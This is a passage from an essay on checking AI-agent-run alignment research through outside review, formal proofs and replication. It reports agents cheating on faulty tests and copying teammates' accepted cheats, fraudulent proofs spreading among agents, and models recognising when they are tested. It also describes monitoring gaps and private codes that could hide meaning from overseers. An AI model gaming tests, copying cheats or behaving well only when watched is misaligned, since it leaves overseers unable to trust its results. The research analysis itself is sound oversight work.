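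Kirgis and colleagues can't say how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but they could study only two papers because grading takes an expert days. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Grading of this quality would be far too slow for 200 claims a week.

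### What outside reviewers need

Outside reviewers also depend on what the developer lets them see. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and call their October review "relatively lightweight". They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But the internal report included examples missing from the public version, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

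To review another part of the same report, METR received a private version and extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It adds that the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Giving reviewers better access doesn't let everyone else check their conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even researchers who had seen it remained uncertain.

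The two reviews of the August report came out on 20 October and 5 November, a longer wait than the 21 days that the fastest version of the assumed campaign takes from start to finish. The wait presumably includes time for arranging access and agreeing on redactions as well as reading. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Outside review can also lead the developer to revise its own report. In May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February report, because the company planned to revise the report in response.

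More agents can't grant reviewers access or settle what a company may keep secret. The developer can save weeks by agreeing on both with reviewers before the checkpoint arrives, and by sharing methods and early results while experiments are still running. Preparing for reviewers can also reveal missed evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-assisted search for cases of unauthorised access to outside systems that missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missing transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, while assembling material for METR.

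### Why a formal proof needs less review

Mathematicians can avoid most of this work by writing a proof in a formal language. A proof checker, a program with a small trusted core, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It doesn't matter whether a person or an agent found the proof, how many attempts failed first, or how convincing the proof looks.

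People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means and that the proof adds no unwanted assumptions. If the theorems are equally easy to state, this check can take as little time for a 100,000-line proof as for a 100-line one. A thousand agents could therefore produce proofs without creating much of a queue for human reviewers.

Interpretability has no comparable rules for deciding whether a model "recognises a test". A program can check a narrower claim, such as that ablating a head lowers a certain score by at least a fifth on 500 listed prompts, but not whether that score measures recognition. Gross and colleagues (2024) used interpretability to derive proofs about how well small models pick the largest number from a list, a task with an exact definition of success. Making a safety claim precise enough for a proof usually means replacing the concept people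 care about with something easier to measure, and someone has to judge whether the replacement is good enough.

### Whether AI should take over the remaining review

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts agree on the correct answer, as with a mathematical proof. A "fuzzy" task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people, such as seeing whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a set of tests implies about a model's hidden motives.

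Errors in such tasks can survive review even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval teaches agents to produce work that people find convincing, so the remaining mistakes tend to be those that people overlook. Agents also make mistakes that human researchers rarely make. They might name a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model it is being tested. They can produce more evidence than anyone can read, and may later produce arguments that nobody can follow. Agents' errors may also be more alike than those of different people.

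Bowkis and colleagues worry just as much about how people combine results that are individually correct. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous motive 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all five miss it 0.03% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises all five as tests and behaves well in every one, the chance of missing the motive rises to about 5%, and a reviewer who checks each test separately would find nothing wrong.

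In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but a developer that wrongly concludes a model is safe may deploy it before that happens. Chen and colleagues chose alignment failures with public benchmarks partly to avoid this problem. Another version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

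The argument also counts against relying on human reviewers, since their judgment is the weak point. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments showing that human review is inconsistent. Two committees of a leading AI conference judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Human reviewers are therefore imperfect, as AI reviewers are, and they are also slower.

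Some review is possible only with AI. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each would need more than 75 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time.

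Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents reliable at fuzzy tasks. One is to train them on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't check. The other is to split a hard judgment into parts that people can check, though existing methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share weaknesses. Neither is ready to replace human judgment about whether a finding justifies a release.

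Until then, a team can use an AI reviewer's objections without trusting its approval. Someone can check the code for a missing ablation in minutes, but confirming that a claim is sound may take as long as reviewing it from scratch. Bai and colleagues similarly say that passing their checks doesn't guarantee good research, while failing them points to specific weaknesses. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Any gaps Claude identifies there are worth investigating, but its approval would be weak evidence about models from its own family.

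## Replicating the results independently

A claim that survives review can still be wrong, because the reviewers may share the first team's blind spots or the experiments may have succeeded by luck. In the assumed campaign, replication takes eight days with unlimited agents, down from 26. How much replication raises confidence in the claim depends on what the second attempt changes.

### What each kind of replication can catch

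| What changes | Errors it can expose | What it has to wait for | Can agents do it all at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rerun the code) | Missing files, misreported numbers | The code, data and checkpoint | Yes |
| The code (rewrite it from the description) | Bugs, undocumented choices | A complete description of a settled claim | Yes, but copies may misread it in the same way |
| The random seed or the data | Lucky runs, unusual prompts | Computing time | Yes, with enough GPUs |
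| The model | Findings peculiar to one model | The other model's weights and a tool for it | Only after each tool has finished training |
| The research group | Assumptions nobody in the first group questioned | People, funding and access | Only the work within the group |

Agents can already do much of the first kind of replication, rerunning the original code, as Bai and colleagues showed with MechEvalAgent. But a rerun repeats any mistakes in the code, and it can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a line in its instructions offered a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers report that this result doesn't seem to replicate through the public API that customers use, and that it depends on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings.

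A team that rewrites the code has to guess whatever the description leaves out. If its result differs from the original, either program could contain the bug, and finding out which one does takes another round of checking.

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training data. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used a single seed throughout. In comparisons with accounts that each contained one false claim, the true account of an activation won 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. That is only one and a half standard errors above chance. Agents could halve the standard error by running a test four times as large in parallel.

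That test has another problem that more data would not fix. A model used as a judge classified only 48% of those rivals as changing the meaning. Even a perfect tool would have won only about 74% of the comparisons, because it would have had to guess on the other 52%. Rerunning the test with new seeds would repeat this flaw, but a team might avoid it by writing its own false accounts.

Repeating an analysis on another model shows how widely a finding holds. Earlier Anthropic research found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Opus 4.6, with a couplet that the model ended with "rabbit". At the line break, the natural language autoencoder's text already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's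 activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

A more direct test, replacing the activation outright, worked on Haiku 3.5 with a tool trained on a different layer, but not on Opus 4.6. The finding still seems to carry over, although the evidence from this test does not. Opus may plan its rhymes differently, or the researchers may have looked at the wrong layer.

Replication by a new group working from scratch can test the most assumptions, but it is the hardest kind to arrange. Natural language autoencoders were replicated this way by accident, because Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. His tool's descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, he took this mostly as confirmation that the conversion to text and back works, not that the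 descriptions are good. Two independent efforts with separate code found the same strength and weakness, which is better evidence than many reruns of either one's code.

### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred checks

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to misread an ambiguous description in the same way and overlook the same alternative explanation. Suppose n checks estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then

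variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent checks, the variance would be σ²/n. Correlated checks are therefore worth

effective number of checks = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Checks | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The formula can also be written as 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which is Amdahl's law with the correlation ρ in place of the serial fraction. Extra copies average out the errors peculiar to each copy, but not the error they all share, so the effective number of checks can never exceed 1/ρ. Four checks with a correlation of 0.1 have an effective number of 3.1, compared with 2.0 for a hundred checks with a correlation of 0.5.

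Many checks end in a yes or a no. If each one wrongly confirms a false claim with probability p, the chance that two checks both do so is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

When a single check wrongly confirms 20% of false claims, a second check cuts that to 4% if the errors are independent, but only to 12% if their correlation is 0.5. A team can estimate the correlation before the campaign, for example by giving two agents the same 500 false claims from a testbed. If each agent wrongly confirms 100 claims, and 60 of those are the same, both agents are wrong on 12% of the claims, so the correlation is 0.5.

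Using models from different developers should lower the correlation, but not to zero, because the models learn from much of the same text. Researchers can easily overlook what two models share. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used an uninvolved model to rewrite the tool's descriptions, but that model had the same pretraining as the tool.

Replicating a result with a different method helps because different methods fail in different ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each dictionary feature contributes to an answer, and found that a feature for numbers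 ending in 91 was active before the calculator ran. The autoencoder's explanations can be plausible but false, though the attribution graph is unlikely to produce the same false explanation.

Using new prompts and texts tests whether a finding holds beyond the original examples. Bringing in new people takes the longest, but they may question an assumption that all the agents share, such as that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Giving copies of one model different instructions is the easiest change and probably helps least.

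### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents' errors can also become correlated during the work if the agents read each other's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and predictions of each experiment recorded in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was faulty, so no correct solution could pass it. They were told not to tailor their code to the tests, but they could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

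When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents could read a file of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check had labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating spread even when the cheats were caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. In another experiment, a one-line note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%.

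Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends a lot on the task.

Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, with a planted first cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Other models behaved differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. With gpt-5.6-terra, 58% cheated after seeing one, compared with 17% otherwise, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. On this task, a team would have learned much more from adding one Claude agent than another hundred copies of gpt-5.6-luna. The ranking may not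 hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Fraudulent proofs spread through a library shared by 100 DeepMind agents working on mathematics, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

An agent that can't reproduce a published interpretability result may be tempted to drop half the prompts if it sees that a teammate matched the result that way. A team should therefore keep agents working on the same replication apart until each has submitted its code and result. The agents will duplicate each other's work, as a replication requires, but this takes no extra calendar time because they work in parallel.

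Starting each replication in a new session should also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

Agents still need early warning of known faults. When the record had no labels, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted it.

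Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. A team replicating an interpretability claim could use prompts that the agents never see as its hidden tests. Removing rejected work from the shared record would also be sensible, although Vaid didn't test whether this helps.

### How outsiders tested natural language autoencoders

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026, but outsiders could not start testing Anthropic's version of the method until the company published it on 7 May. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models. By 17 May, anyone could use Anthropic's autoencoders for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' internals.

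Neuronpedia limited each user to 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. Explaining 50 tokens in each of 500 transcripts would take at least 13 hours through one account, however many agents shared it. Researchers could ask for a higher limit or run the tools themselves.

That summer, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner used the released code to train their own tools for the model Qwen2.5-7B. They worked in MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and wanted to know how much the tools depend on the guesses Claude writes for the first stage of training. A tool they trained on false guesses reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one (0.68 against 0.70), although 99.3% of its claims were implausible given the text.

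The normal tool's claims were mostly implausible too. After the first stage, 21% of them fitted the text, and reinforcement learning reduced that share to 7.6%. Reconstruction may depend on a few true words. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and a tool trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses still scored 0.67.

The study also found some robustness. When Claude ended every guess with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed that demand completely within 100 steps. The false guesses survived, probably because they still varied with the text and could therefore help reconstruction.

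In response to a reader's question, one of the researchers later trained two more tools, one in the normal way and one to quote the text itself. Both apparently scored about 0.67, while the earlier normal tool scored 0.70. If chance can move the score by 0.03, the gap between 0.68 and 0.70 may be noise. Chance is much less likely to explain the tenfold gap in plausible claims, but that gap also comes from one run of each kind.

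Zhang and Turner changed the people, the first-stage guesses and the amount of data, using 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. They didn't change the code, so any bug in Anthropic's code would have affected their tools too. Their results don't show how often the much larger tool for Opus 4.6 is wrong.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites the study in a draft dated 22 October, so the study was public by then, 168 days after the original paper. Computation probably accounts for little of the delay. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, a model about four times larger, took 1.5 days, and the different versions could train in parallel. The delay more likely depended on when people took up the question and on the programme's calendar. Agents could have run the same experiment within days of the original paper's publication on 7 May, if someone had thought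 of it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not seem to have replied in the public discussion of the study, though their paper had already warned that training doesn't reward accurate descriptions. The closest to a reply is the November paper by Bazzani and Mossing, who trained their tools to make fewer false claims. Mossing apparently also co-wrote the original paper.

Other outside checks gave mixed results. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) looked for private codes, meaning false wording that the second half of the tool relies on to rebuild the activation. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew the right answers, pairs of models consistently developed these codes under standard training. But a released tool for Qwen2.5-7B seemed to rely on the gist of its descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also found little sign of codes, since shuffling the points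 in a description or translating it into French barely affected reconstruction. Private codes are therefore a risk of the method, but nobody has shown that the released tools use them.

An October study from the University of Southern Denmark, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, was more favourable. The researchers tested the tool on model organisms trained to hide a secret word. It revealed the word for most of them when given the difference between the organism's activations and the original model's.

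These checks are less independent than they look. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, and Zhang and Turner's study all tested tools for Qwen2.5-7B. Bazzani and Mossing used Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family. Three more studies of Qwen2.5-7B would be quicker to run than one study of a frontier model, but they would add much less.

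### When replication can overlap with review

In the fastest version of the assumed campaign, experiments end on day 8, review on day 13 and replication on day 21. Replication could start earlier.

| When replication starts | Finish if review leaves the claim unchanged | Finish if review changes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| After review (day 13) | Day 21 | Day 21 |
| At the same time as review (day 8) | Day 16 | Day 21 |
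| At the same time as the first team (day 0) | Day 13 | Day 21 |

The last row assumes that the second team spends two days training its own dictionary and six on experiments, and that enough reviewers are available to read both teams' results in five days. Starting early never delays the finish under these assumptions, but it wastes computing time if the reviewers change the claim.

Agents should rerun the code before or during review, because the reviewers need to know if the rerun fails. If the claim's wording is likely to change, the second team should wait until the reviewers have settled it before rewriting the code from the description. Otherwise the team may spend eight days testing an outdated claim.

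A second team can start on day 0 only if someone can state the question in advance, such as whether adding a certain direction raises measured awareness of being tested. Nobody could have stated one beforehand for Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. The second team also needs to work without seeing the first team's results or the reviewers' comments, or its errors will be correlated with theirs.

### When only the developer has the weights

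Outsiders can test a closed model's behaviour through its API, though with difficulties like those in the odd-number experiment. They can also test the method on open models such as Qwen2.5-7B. But they can't measure the closed model's activations or train a tool to read them, so results on Qwen2.5-7B can't confirm or refute the claim that Opus 4.6 recognised 26% of SWE-bench problems as tests.

All direct checks of such a claim then come from one company, whose teams are likely to share code, assumptions and an interest in the outcome. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten internal teams are equivalent to 1.8 independent checks. One internal team and one outside team are equivalent to the same number if their errors have a correlation of 0.1.

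A developer that won't release its weights can still run an outside group's code on them and return the results. The group can write its analysis in advance so that the developer can't choose the most flattering one. But the group has to trust that the developer used the right checkpoint. Each follow-up question requires another exchange. If an exchange takes three days, five take 15 days, even if the outside group's agents write the next round of code in a minute.
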